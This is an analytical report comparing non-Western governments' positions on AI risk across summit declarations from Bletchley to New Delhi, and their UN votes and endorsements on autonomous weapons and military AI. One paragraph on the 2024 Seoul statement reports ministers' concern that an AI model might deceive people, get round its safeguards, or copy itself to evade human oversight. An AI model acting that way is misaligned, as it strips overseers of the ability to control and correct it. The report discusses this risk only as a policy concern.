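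Singapore had released AI Verify, its toolkit for testing AI systems, as open-source software in June, and more than 90 companies had joined the foundation that develops it. At the summit, Singapore also agreed to work with Britain's new AI Safety Institute on testing. Prime Minister Lee Hsien Loong welcomed this after attending the leaders' session online, according to the Singapore Economic Development Board's *Better global understanding, cooperation needed for safe, ethical AI development* (2023). He gave self-driving cars and doctors who rely on AI diagnoses as examples of AI's ethical problems.

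All three governments agreed to test frontier models, but in these statements their leaders and ministers gave reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. They may have chosen examples that voters would recognise. They may also have valued a place beside the United States and Britain, whatever they thought of the danger. There is good evidence that they supported testing, but not that they privately feared catastrophe.

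### The Gulf states

The most alarming language came from the United Arab Emirates. *'Big catastrophe' looms if it takes too long to regulate AI* (Cabral, 2023) reports that Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, told a Dubai conference three weeks before the Bletchley summit that the world must address AI's risks now to prevent any "big catastrophe". The remark shows that the country's most senior AI official wanted governments to act early. His phrase resembles the "catastrophic harm" of the Bletchley Declaration, but it could equally describe a collapse in employment or a failure of the power grid, so the wording alone does not show that he shared the British position.

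Abdullah Al-Ghamdi, who heads Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, represented the kingdom at Bletchley. In his speech he stressed the need for collaboration and a shared understanding of the risks of frontier AI, according to Saudi Gazette's *Saudi Arabia affirms commitment to AI for humanity* (2023). The first of Britain's five published objectives for the summit was "a shared understanding of the risks posed by frontier AI". Al-Ghamdi was endorsing Britain's agenda in nearly the same words, so his endorsement reveals little about which risks worried the Saudi government.

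### Governments with no recorded position

Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda, Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, the Philippines, Israel and Türkiye all sent delegations and signed the summit's declaration, but their signatures do not show which risks worried them. Britain's published summaries do not include what any of them argued. Their ministers may well have spoken about AI risk in the plenary, in parliament or to newspapers at home, so this omission is not evidence that they were indifferent.

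The nearest substitutes are regional or joint projects, which are poor guides to national opinion. For example, Kenya, Japan, Morocco, Singapore, Spain, Britain and the United States co-convened a UN event in September 2023 on using AI to meet the UN's development goals, according to *Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan's Remarks at the 78th UNGA* (Singapore Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023). This suggests that Kenya's government saw AI as a tool of development, but it doesn't show what else the government thought about AI. The British and American governments co-convened the same event, and they were setting up institutes to study AI's dangers.

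The UK government reports that people at Bletchley also mentioned the African Union's work on a continental AI strategy and the Santiago Declaration on AI ethics, which Latin American and Caribbean governments had just agreed in Chile. ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc that includes Indonesia and the Philippines, was developing a guide on AI governance and ethics. Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information quotes Teo as saying that ASEAN's members had managed this despite being at different stages of AI development and digital access.

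### Developing countries in the summit's records

The roundtable summaries record concerns about poorer countries but don't name who raised them. According to the UK government, these concerns came up on the first day in sessions on society, national policy, international cooperation and science. Participants called for governments to build their capacity together, perhaps with shared resources, and to tackle the digital divide through education. They wanted international partnerships that "narrow global inequalities rather than widen them". The scientists warned against a concentration of power like that of the internet and asked for "geographical and linguistic inclusion".

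In a session led by Marietje Schaake of Stanford University, participants called AI's known effects on society "an existential threat to democracy", human rights and equality. In debates about frontier AI, "existential" usually refers to the end of humanity or the permanent loss of its future. The participants used it for harm from systems already in use, giving that harm the same rhetorical weight.

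The summaries of the three sessions on misuse, leaps in capability and loss of control do not mention developing countries. Britain had given those sessions narrow subjects, so the omission does not necessarily mean that delegates from poorer states stayed quiet. It still matters, because a pathogen designed with a chatbot would do the most damage where hospitals and laboratories are weakest.

The second day's sessions were closer to what poorer countries usually ask for in AI diplomacy. The UK government reports that some ministers worried about deepfakes in the many elections due in 2024, and that participants saw uses for AI in translation, food supply, health care and disaster response. In its overall summary, it adds that some participants ranked access to data and computing power among the most critical needs, while others raised the risk of monopolies. Participants also discussed how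 AI trained on biased data affects some groups more than others.

Britain wrote these summaries, and nobody from a government or institution in Africa, Latin America or the Middle East chaired a roundtable on either day. Hall and Ray note that short notice and travel costs also helped keep the number of independent voices from the Global South low. Participants from outside government learned that they were coming a month or less before the summit, when a British visa took three weeks on average.

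### The testing statement and the two tiers

The smaller group that met on 2 November to agree on testing frontier models said models should be tested for capabilities that threaten national security, public safety or society. Its governments planned to invest in public testing capacity, exchange staff and work towards common methods and eventually common standards. Their statement is not binding, and it is full of qualifiers such as "as appropriate" and "depending on their circumstances". The UK government lists ten participating companies, all American except France's Mistral AI and the London-based Google DeepMind.

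No Global South state, India included, was among the eleven participants (ten countries and the European Union). The statement refers to cooperation between governments with "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Capability only partly explains the membership. Australia, Canada, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea and Singapore all took part, though none of the ten companies had its headquarters in any of them. India had a large software industry and was about to chair GPAI, but did not take part. Alignment explains the list better, and Rishi Sunak described the group as "like-minded". It is not on record whether Britain offered India a place. Less than six weeks later, Narendra Modi called for protocols for testing frontier AI, so India's absence is poor evidence that it opposed testing.

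China's position is less clear. Britain did not list it among the second day's participants, and Wu did not appear in the group photograph. The next day his ministry said he had been present, Reuters reported in *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. Oliver Dowden, Britain's deputy prime minister, had said that it "might not be appropriate for China to join" some sessions of like-minded countries. The Chinese ministry declined to say why China had not agreed to the testing proposal. China had no obvious objection to testing in principle, since it had called for testing in its own initiative.

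Accounts also differ on which meeting Wu attended. Hall and Ray place him in the leaders' closed meetings, while Reuters refers to a ministerial one. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT describes two gatherings, a ministerial meeting of 28 countries over both days and a leaders' session on the second. If Wu attended only the ministerial meeting, which was the larger of the two, the British list was accurate.

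The larger group was the summit's first tier. Its members signed the declaration, discussed risks and opportunities, and could nominate experts for Yoshua Bengio's scientific report. The second tier, which had eleven members, dealt with the companies and their next models. Those eleven planned to share test results with other countries where a model would be deployed, if they could do so "safely, securely and appropriately". Countries outside the second tier had no right to the results and no say in the tests, so Kenya, for instance, could not insist that anyone check whether a model's safeguards work in Swahili.

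The division continued after the summit. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists the same governments at the leaders' session of the Seoul summit in May 2024, with Australia joining only the final document. In October 2023, China had complained about exclusive groups that stop other countries from developing AI. This group looks exclusive, but an agreement to test models does not do that. For a government worried about dependence, the more practical objection is that eleven participants and ten companies would judge the safety of products that everyone else was going to use.

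The table gives each government's position as its leaders, ministers or official documents expressed it in 2023. "None recorded" means the British summaries attribute no view to that government, though it may have stated one elsewhere.

| Government | Main worry | Main request | 2023 initiative |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Unpredictable risks; barriers to technology | Equal right to develop AI; a UN institution | Global AI Governance Initiative |
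| Japan | Fake images and disinformation | International rules for advanced AI | Hiroshima AI Process |
| South Korea | Disinformation; the digital gap | A UN organisation; safety that does not slow industry | Digital Bill of Rights |
| Singapore | Scams, cyberattacks, disinformation | A voice for small and developing states | Open-source release of AI Verify |
| United Arab Emirates | An unspecified "big catastrophe" | Early action on risks | None identified |
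| Saudi Arabia | Frontier AI risks in general | Shared understanding and collaboration | None identified |
| Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | None recorded | None recorded | African Union strategy, in preparation |
| Brazil, Chile | None recorded | None recorded | Santiago Declaration, a regional text |
| Indonesia, Philippines | None recorded | None recorded | ASEAN guide, in preparation |
| Israel, Türkiye | None recorded | None recorded | None identified |

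## What the joint declarations say about risk, from Bletchley to New Delhi

The declaration signed at Bletchley Park in November 2023 contains the word "risk" 18 times. The declaration of the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026 does not contain the word, although 26 of the 28 Bletchley countries signed both. Between the two summits, governments also issued a ministerial statement in Seoul, a summit statement in Paris and a BRICS leaders' statement on AI. BRICS leaders addressed AI again in September 2026. None of these texts is a treaty, so no court will enforce them.

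### Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley Declaration, published by the UK government, warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" only from the most capable models. The signatories were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they expected harm to come from deliberate misuse or from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The declaration's list of principles, from fairness to data protection, and its promise of a "pro-innovation" approach repeat the G20's New Delhi text of two months earlier almost word for word. It also welcomes policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. A government with little interest in frontier AI could therefore still find plenty to support.

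Six months later, the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) replaced "catastrophic" with "severe" but described the dangers in much more detail. Ministers recognised that a model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making or using chemical or biological weapons, or might "evade human oversight" by deceiving people, getting round its safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They planned to work with companies on thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the Paris summit.

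India signed this statement, which describes loss of control far more concretely than Indian ministers are known to have done in 2023. Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates also signed. The 27 countries listed include all the Bletchley countries except Brazil, China and Ireland, plus Mexico and New Zealand. Brazil and China, two of the largest non-Western states, are therefore not signatories to the joint text that is most explicit about frontier risk.

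### Paris and BRICS

The agenda had begun to move away from frontier risk by the Paris summit of February 2025, which France and India co-chaired a year before the New Delhi summit. The title of its final text, the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), reflects the change. Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* lists five themes, none of which is frontier models: jobs, trust, international governance, AI that serves the public interest, and culture together with innovation. The signatories still wanted AI to be "safe, secure and trustworthy", but they now mentioned this in the same sentence as ethics and accessibility. ThePrint's *Paris summit calls for human-centric approach* adds that the summit called for urgent action on inequality and for help to developing countries in building capacity.

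In July 2025, under Brazil's chairmanship, the BRICS leaders issued a statement on the global governance of AI that covers only non-military AI. They discussed risk freely but mostly described present harms: biased systems, fake images and video, lost jobs, and the misuse of cultural heritage that is poorly represented in training data. They also worried that relying too much on AI might weaken people's thinking. Their examples of malicious use were fraud, cyberattacks and data manipulation, with no mention of biological weapons. They promised to address "both immediate and long-term risks" and to keep ultimate authority with humans.

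In one paragraph of their statement, the BRICS leaders asked for a "prudent approach" to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI that could match people at most intellectual work. They said that AGI "concentrated in the hands of a few actors" could worsen inequality and create new kinds of technological dependence. This concern about who controls AI differs from the one raised at Bletchley, where governments worried that people might lose control of powerful AI. The BRICS leaders wanted the United Nations to be at the centre of AI governance and every country to have the right to develop AI and write its own rules.

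### What replaced "risk" in New Delhi

Four texts bear New Delhi's name. The G20 and GPAI issued the first two in 2023, the AI Impact Summit issued the third, and BRICS issued the fourth in September 2026. The table compares the AI Impact Summit's declaration with those from the Bletchley and Seoul summits, which American allies hosted, and with the BRICS statement, which was also negotiated with a developing country in the chair.

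| Word | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | BRICS, July 2025 | AI Impact Summit, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| risk | 18 | 22 | 10 | 0 |
| safety | 12 | 20 | 4 | 0 |
| frontier | 8 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| catastrophic | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| security | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| access | 0 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| sovereignty | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

These figures include plurals but exclude titles, section headings and related words such as "cybersecurity" and "accessible". They are a crude measure, since the only "security" at Bletchley is food security, and two of the mentions of "safety" in Seoul concern "social safety nets" and the protection of employees. The AI Impact Summit's declaration is also the shortest of the four, but at Bletchley's rate per word it would still have contained "risk" more than ten times.

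The New Delhi text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has a short section headed "Secure and Trusted AI". Its key sentence clearly derives from the Bletchley declaration, in which governments affirmed that "deepening our understanding of these potential risks", and of how to address them, was "especially urgent". In New Delhi, governments noted that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important", replacing "risks" with "security aspects" and dropping the urgency. They also recognised the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures", technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest.

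The New Delhi declaration also dropped present harms, and contains nothing about deepfakes, fraud, bias, privacy or human rights. It comes closest to naming a problem when it mentions AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources. Its passages on retraining workers also imply that AI will disrupt jobs, though they don't mention job losses. Most of the declaration concerns who gets to use AI and for what, rather than distant dangers or the everyday ones that developing countries care about.

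The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft that officials sent to the EU's telecommunications working party on 10 February, nine days before the date on the final text. The draft and the final text differ only in small corrections of grammar and spelling, and in the number and names of the signatories, which the draft leaves blank, so delegates did not cut the word "risk" in last-minute negotiations at the summit. However, the cover sheet calls the draft "revised", so there was at least one earlier version, which may have been more explicit about risk.

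India also chaired BRICS in 2026, and the group's leaders adopted a broad declaration in New Delhi on 12 September. The Xinhua news agency's report, *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (Zhang, 2026), mentions AI in one sentence, about its "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development. The BRICS foreign ministers had used similar language in May and called for AI resources to be made more accessible, according to The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity*. The Xinhua report is thin evidence that BRICS had abandoned the concerns it listed in 2025, because a news summary leaves out most of a long declaration and reflects what the agency chose to report.

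### Who signed in New Delhi

The Indian foreign ministry lists 90 countries and two organisations as signatories of the New Delhi declaration. The organisations are the European Union and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming projects in poor countries. The countries include the United States and China, Russia and Ukraine, and Iran and Israel. Twelve African countries signed, compared with three at Bletchley, as did every South Asian country except Pakistan and Afghanistan.

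Nigeria and Türkiye are the only Bletchley countries missing from the list of New Delhi signatories. Both had signed the much more demanding Seoul statement, and nothing in the New Delhi text would have required more of them, so protest seems an unlikely reason for their absence. South Africa is also missing, and is the only BRICS member that did not sign. A government may be missing because it objected, because its approval came too late, or because it sent nobody with authority to sign.

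Press reports put the number of signatories between 86 and 91, partly because some outlets counted only countries while others included organisations, and partly because the list seems to have grown after the summit closed. On 21 February, the Indian state broadcaster reported 88 "countries and international organisations" in News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), or 86 countries without the two organisations. The Free Press Journal's *AI Impact Summit 2026* reported the same total as 88 countries. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* and TV BRICS's *Representatives of 91 countries and international organisations sign AI Impact Summit Declaration* both give 91, one fewer than the foreign ministry's total of 92. The ministry's figure is the best one to use because it comes with names.

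### What the companies promised

AI companies at the summit voluntarily committed to share anonymised, aggregated data on how people use AI, which could help governments plan for changes in jobs and skills. Their other voluntary commitment was to strengthen their tests of how well models work in different languages and cultural settings.

These commitments are about measuring AI's use and usefulness, not its dangers. The data might show that Indian programmers use a model far more than Indian nurses do, but not whether the model can help someone make a pathogen. The Bletchley statement on testing, by contrast, was about dangerous capabilities.

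The commitment on languages has some bearing on safety. In Seoul, ministers had asked for safety tests that take account of "cultural and linguistic diversity". A company could meet the New Delhi commitment by running such tests, but also by checking only that its model translates well and answers questions correctly.

### Why the language changed

India's priorities explain much of what the New Delhi declaration says. India organised the summit around seven "Chakras", or pillars: skills, access, trust, energy efficiency, science, shared AI resources and economic growth. Only the trust pillar left obvious room for discussing dangers. Access to computing power and data had also been India's main theme at the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) in 2023, and the declaration endorses a voluntary Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, which aims to widen that access.

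India's agenda explains why the declaration gives so much space to access, but not why it mentions no harms. India's ministers had often talked about harm to users in 2023, so a text that simply reflected the host's wishes would probably have included some of it. Prime Minister Narendra Modi spoke at the summit about protecting children online, TV BRICS reports, but the declaration does not mention children.

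The growth in membership is a weaker explanation. More signatories mean more potential objectors, but the balance between Western and non-Western states hardly changed. If Mexico, Central America and the Caribbean are counted as non-Western, the non-Western share was 57 per cent at Bletchley (16 of 28 countries) and 56 per cent in New Delhi (50 of 90). Developing countries do not avoid the word "risk" either. The BRICS leaders, including Modi, had used it ten times seven months before the New Delhi summit.

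The third explanation is American opposition to global rules on AI. The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris statement three weeks after taking office, but it signed the New Delhi declaration. The words "inclusive" and "sustainable", which are in the title of the Paris statement, do not appear in the New Delhi declaration. It also omits "governance", "regulation" and "United Nations", and uses "voluntary" ten times. India's programme for the summit had named two of the pillars "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment", but in the declaration they became "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment".

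Those two changes are the best clue to what happened, because they moved the text away from the vocabulary India had chosen for itself and towards the vocabulary Washington preferred. The evidence is circumstantial, since no public record shows who asked for which word, and India may have made the changes in advance to avoid a refusal like the one in Paris. American opposition to rules doesn't fully explain the loss of "risk", because governments can name a danger without regulating it. The most plausible account combines the first and third explanations. India wanted a summit about access with as many signatures as possible, including the American one, and was willing to give up its own language on safety to get them.

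### The complaint that the text is too generic

Critics find the declaration too generic, and its wording largely supports that criticism. Its signatories "take note of" or "recognize" a series of voluntary initiatives, including a Global AI Impact Commons for successful uses of AI and a network of scientific institutions. They set no deadlines, promise no money and assign no duties to any institution, so a government could sign without changing anything it does. The signatories of the Bletchley Declaration, which was also not binding, at least agreed on a problem and promised to study it together.

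Defenders point to the number and range of the signatories. News On AIR called the result "a broad-based global consensus" on using AI for economic growth and social good. India got the United States and China to sign the same text, which France had failed to do a year earlier. Defenders can also argue that the projects attached to the declaration matter more than its text. The Trusted AI Commons, for example, is meant to collect tools, benchmarks and good practice that any country can adapt. A government that cannot afford a testing institute might find free tests more useful than another warning about catastrophe.

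The defence is more convincing about the projects than about the consensus. Ninety governments agreed that AI should benefit everyone, but none of them had disputed this before. The usefulness of the Commons depends on its contents, and the declaration does not require anyone to contribute a test for dangerous capabilities.

### What a signature reveals about one government

Britain still had an institute that tests frontier models when it signed the New Delhi declaration, which does not mention catastrophic risk, so its signature does not mean it had stopped worrying about such risk. The same caution should apply to Kenya or Indonesia, whose views are less well known. A signature shows that a government found the text acceptable, and a missing word shows only that the drafters left it out or that someone with influence objected.

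Smaller groups can make blunter statements because fewer governments have to agree. On 21 September 2026, as the UN's annual gathering of leaders began in New York, leaders of more than 20 countries called for binding safety measures for advanced AI. They warned that its development could outpace people's ability to control it, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). The call came seven months after the New Delhi summit and nine days after the BRICS declaration. These leaders were still concerned about loss of control, even though the summit text no longer mentioned it.

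Two weeks later a different small group endorsed a very different text, the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. Led by the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios, it is a plan to speed up research with "Super Intelligence". People who worry about frontier risk often use "superintelligence" for an AI far more capable than humans, which they fear nobody could control. The Kyoto Vision uses the term for a research tool. Its endorsers promise researchers better access to AI, data and computing power, new kinds of funding, and more support for young scientists, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). The 17 endorsers included Indonesia, Chile, Argentina, Kazakhstan, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, but not India.

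The table shows how selected governments dealt with five of the texts. A dash means that the government was not a BRICS member.

| Government | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | BRICS, July 2025 | AI Impact Summit, 2026 | Kyoto, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Indonesia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
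| United Arab Emirates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chile | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes |
| Kenya | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | No |
| Nigeria | Yes | Yes | – | No | No |
| Türkiye | Yes | Yes | – | No | No |
| South Africa | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Indonesia's row shows that in three years its government accepted that AI could do catastrophic harm, that a model might deceive people and copy itself, that AGI might entrench dependence on a few actors, and that "Super Intelligence" should be built into scientific work. These positions are compatible, but it is hard to tell from them which one Indonesian ministers would fund. Indonesia may simply want to take part whenever other countries discuss AI.

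India's refusals are as hard to interpret as Indonesia's signatures. On 15 November, six weeks after the Kyoto Vision, India joined the United States and eight other countries in a declaration on protecting "super intelligence" supply chains, as reported in Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026). Its absence from the Kyoto Vision therefore does not clearly show caution about superintelligence or distance from Washington. The signatories of the November declaration, members of an American-led coalition called Pax Silica, warned of stolen technology, hostile control of infrastructure, economic coercion and excessive dependence on particular suppliers. India was evidently willing to sign a text about AI-related dangers in 2026, at least when those dangers came from rival states and fragile supply chains.

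## How these states voted and signed on military AI

On 1 November 2023, the day the Bletchley summit opened, India voted against the first UN General Assembly resolution on lethal autonomous weapons, the only one of the summit's 28 countries to do so. UN voting records list each country's vote, so they show differences that a consensus declaration does not.

A lethal autonomous weapon selects targets and uses force against them without human intervention. The Express Tribune (2026) reports that countries are already developing and using such weapons. The software in these weapons can be far simpler than a frontier model, so a government may worry about one and not the other.

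### Where governments discuss military AI

Each of the UN's 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly, and resolutions like these are not binding. The Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes on a draft first, and the full Assembly votes on it some weeks later.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and booby traps, has almost 130 parties. Its group of experts on autonomous weapons works by consensus, so any state can block a result. Governments have also discussed military AI at the REAIM (Responsible AI in the Military Domain) conferences, which produce voluntary texts that each government can endorse or ignore.

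### The first vote

Austria put forward the 2023 draft resolution on autonomous weapons with 42 co-sponsors, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The draft stressed an "urgent need" to address the weapons and asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report, but it did not ban anything, according to the United Nations. The First Committee approved it by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *First Committee 28th meeting* (2023). India, Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia voted against it.

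The full Assembly adopted the text as resolution 78/241 on 22 December, by 152 votes to 4 with 11 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023). Most of the fall in support came from absences, since 26 members did not vote. Niger moved from opposition to abstention, while Madagascar and South Sudan moved from support to abstention. The non-Western states that had signed the Bletchley Declaration all voted the same way both times:

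| Vote in 2023 | Non-Western Bletchley signatories |
|---|---|
| In favour | Brazil, Chile, Indonesia, Japan, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines, Rwanda, Singapore, South Korea |
| Abstained | China, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates |
| Against | India |

Pakistan, which was not at Bletchley, voted in favour.

Human Rights Watch points out that China, India, Iran, Israel and Türkiye, none of which supported the resolution, have been investing heavily in autonomous weapons and other military uses of AI. This suggests that states expecting to build such weapons resist rules on them, though an arms industry is not enough to explain a vote. The United States and South Korea also have large ones and voted in favour.

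### One vote, several positions

The governments that voted yes wanted different things. Egypt wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and told the committee that an algorithm might determine what is legal but "can never determine what is ethical". Pakistan wanted a new protocol to the CCW with prohibitions and regulations. Indonesia liked that the resolution brought in states outside the CCW, and Brazil thought the experts might benefit from "fresher views".

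Japan and South Korea also voted yes, but they preferred a proposal they had made with the United States and four other countries. That proposal mainly clarifies how existing law applies to the weapons. South Korea warned against "an arbitrary deadline" and asked for a balance between the benefits and risks of new technology. The United States said the time was not right to start negotiating a binding treaty.

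China abstained, although its delegate went further than the Americans by saying that China supported negotiating a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right", after states had agreed on definitions. He objected that the draft moved the debate out of the CCW and blurred the difference between autonomous weapons in general and lethal ones. China's conditions could postpone a treaty indefinitely, and a narrow definition of "lethal" might exempt most of the systems that armies want. Still, the abstention is poor evidence that China considered the weapons harmless.

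Russia came closest to denying the danger, arguing that autonomous weapons can do their tasks better than human operators and make fewer errors. It also called the draft one-sided. Iran abstained because the draft lacked a clear definition and welcomed an event that "intentionally excludes certain member States". Saudi Arabia explained its position on ammunition that day but gave no reason for abstaining on autonomous weapons.

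### India's move from no to yes

India abstained on the next resolution, in November 2024, and voted for the one after that, in November 2025. The table gives votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | India's committee vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Against |
| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | In favour |

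The committee totals for 2024 come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), and those for 2025 from the same campaign (Stop Killer Robots, 2025). The full Assembly's totals come from the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and its record for 2025.

In 2024 the draft resolution mandated talks in New York open to every UN member. India (2024) called parallel processes "a duplication of efforts and resources" and abstained on two of the draft's operative paragraphs. It said the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was the right place to balance "military necessity and humanitarian imperatives", and that states needed to agree on definitions before going further.

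The 2025 text centred on the CCW, calling on the convention's members to complete a set of elements for an instrument "with a view to future negotiation", according to Stop Killer Robots. India (2025) thanked the sponsors for accommodating its concerns, voted in favour and repeated that the CCW was the appropriate forum. The UN General Assembly's draft lists Brazil, Mexico, the Philippines and Sri Lanka among the sponsors. Sponsoring a text is better evidence of support than voting for it, because sponsors sign on before they know how others will vote.

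India's shift therefore shows that the choice of forum mattered to it. India said almost the same things about autonomous weapons in both years, so the shift is not evidence that it had become more worried about them.

In October 2026, 163 states backed another resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. That total is close to those of the three previous years. The total alone does not show whether India kept its new position or whether any of the 2023 abstainers changed theirs.

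### Was forum India's real objection?

India's preference for the CCW can't fully explain its vote in 2023. Japan, South Korea, Australia and the United States shared that preference and voted yes. South Africa thought the Secretary-General's report would undercut the CCW and cost too much, but it abstained only on the paragraph about the report and supported the resolution as a whole, as India could have done.

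The committee also voted separately on parts of the text, and India's votes suggest it had other objections. India only abstained on the request for a report, the step that took the matter beyond the CCW. But it voted against a paragraph on human rights, as did Belarus, North Korea, Mali and Russia. It also cast the only vote against the paragraph expressing concern about an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of autonomous weapons to armed groups.

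India may have cast that lone vote because it objected to the wording, not because it dismissed the danger. A government can fear an arms race and still reject language that might later restrict its own weapons. When India opposed a paragraph of the 2024 preamble, it complained of "contentious concepts on which there is no agreement" and of a scope wider than lethal autonomous weapons. China made much the same complaint in 2023.

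India objected more consistently to human rights law. It opposed a reference to it in 2024 and abstained on one in 2025. India supported a separate 2025 resolution about AI in the military domain, but India (2025) said that humanitarian law, the law of war, governs armed conflict and that the country "does not accept obligations" from human rights law there. Human rights law generally sets a stricter test for killing than humanitarian law, which allows soldiers to kill enemy combatants, so India's position leaves its forces more freedom to use AI in combat.

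### The critics' answer

Critics of the CCW argue that its reliance on consensus suits states that want no rules. Pakistan noted that by 2023 CCW members had discussed autonomous weapons for almost a decade. Egypt called the progress "quite minimal" and blamed states that believed they could keep "absolute dominance" in the technology. Brazil, which had chaired the expert group in 2022 and 2023, said some states hoping to develop autonomous weapons wanted to understand what the weapons could do before committing themselves.

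The best defence of India's position is that the CCW includes the states that make the weapons. Russia said that all the key states doing research on them were taking part. A treaty that those states refuse to join would mainly bind countries with nothing to give up. The expert group has also made more progress since 2023. In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the group's draft text. By September 2026, 76 states had said the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Seventy of them were CCW members, a majority of the convention's membership. The convention's African members also supported the text as a group and wanted a binding instrument.

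On 5 September 2026, nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) calls this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty. At the CCW talks in November, opposition from the United States and Russia weakened the agreement, which left open whether future measures would be binding, according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). This supports the critics' complaint about consensus, since a majority could not decide the outcome, but a majority vote would not have made the United States or Russia obey a treaty either.

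India took an active part in these talks, and Automated Decision Research counts it among 21 countries that spoke between five and nine times at the March 2026 session. But in September the Geneva-based group Lex International named India, with the United States, Russia and Israel, among the "key opponents of negotiations", The Express Tribune reports. Lex International funds work on policy issues and criticised these countries for their stance, so it is not neutral. Still, if it is right, India voted in 2025 for a text that looked ahead to "future negotiation" and then resisted starting negotiations. These positions are compatible because the phrase gives no date.

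### The technology gap

Indian diplomats have also argued at the CCW that controls on autonomous weapons should not widen the technology gap between states. India did not repeat this argument when explaining its UN votes in 2024 and 2025, so the argument is better evidence of a long-standing worry than of India's reasons for those votes.

A treaty on autonomous weapons might allow systems that pass expensive reliability tests and ban cruder ones. India would then have to match the richer producers, buy from them or do without. The worry has a precedent in the treaty banning cluster munitions, weapons that scatter many small bombs. Brazil told the First Committee in 2023 that the ban exempts munitions with sophisticated mechanisms, which only a few countries with advanced defence industries make. Egypt and Russia made similar complaints.

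Brazil and Egypt nonetheless voted for the resolution on autonomous weapons. Egypt drew the opposite conclusion from the same inequality, arguing that the UN should develop "equitable" rules because some states expected to dominate. A general ban narrows the gap for a country with no prospect of building the weapons, but India is trying to catch up, and a ban could stop it before it does. The argument about a technology gap is therefore partly about India's own arms industry, even when Indian diplomats present it as being about developing countries.

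### Voluntary texts on military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM conferences outside the UN. China endorsed the first text, the Call to Action issued at The Hague in February 2023, but not the Blueprint for Action issued in Seoul in September 2024. India endorsed neither. At the third conference, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present backed the final declaration. China and the United States declined.

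At the Hague conference, the United States introduced its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it promise to use military AI in line with international law, test it properly and keep senior officials responsible for the riskiest uses. Almost 60 states had endorsed it by late 2024, including Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Israel and Türkiye. India, China, Brazil, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia had not.

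These endorsements follow alliances more closely than the UN votes do. Israel and Türkiye abstained on autonomous weapons at the UN but endorsed the American declaration, which restricts no particular weapon and came from their main military partner. Brazil voted in favour at the UN but did not endorse the declaration. Egypt told the First Committee in 2023 that guidelines on military AI should not get in the way of a ban on fully autonomous weapons, and that the work belonged under the UN. A government with this view can refuse a voluntary code because it wants stricter rules.

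It is harder to explain why India did not endorse the REAIM texts by its preference for the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), because the REAIM conferences covered military AI in general, including non-weapon uses such as planning and logistics. But India was not refusing to discuss military AI, since it voted for the UN's 2025 resolution on the subject.

### Danger, rivals and habit

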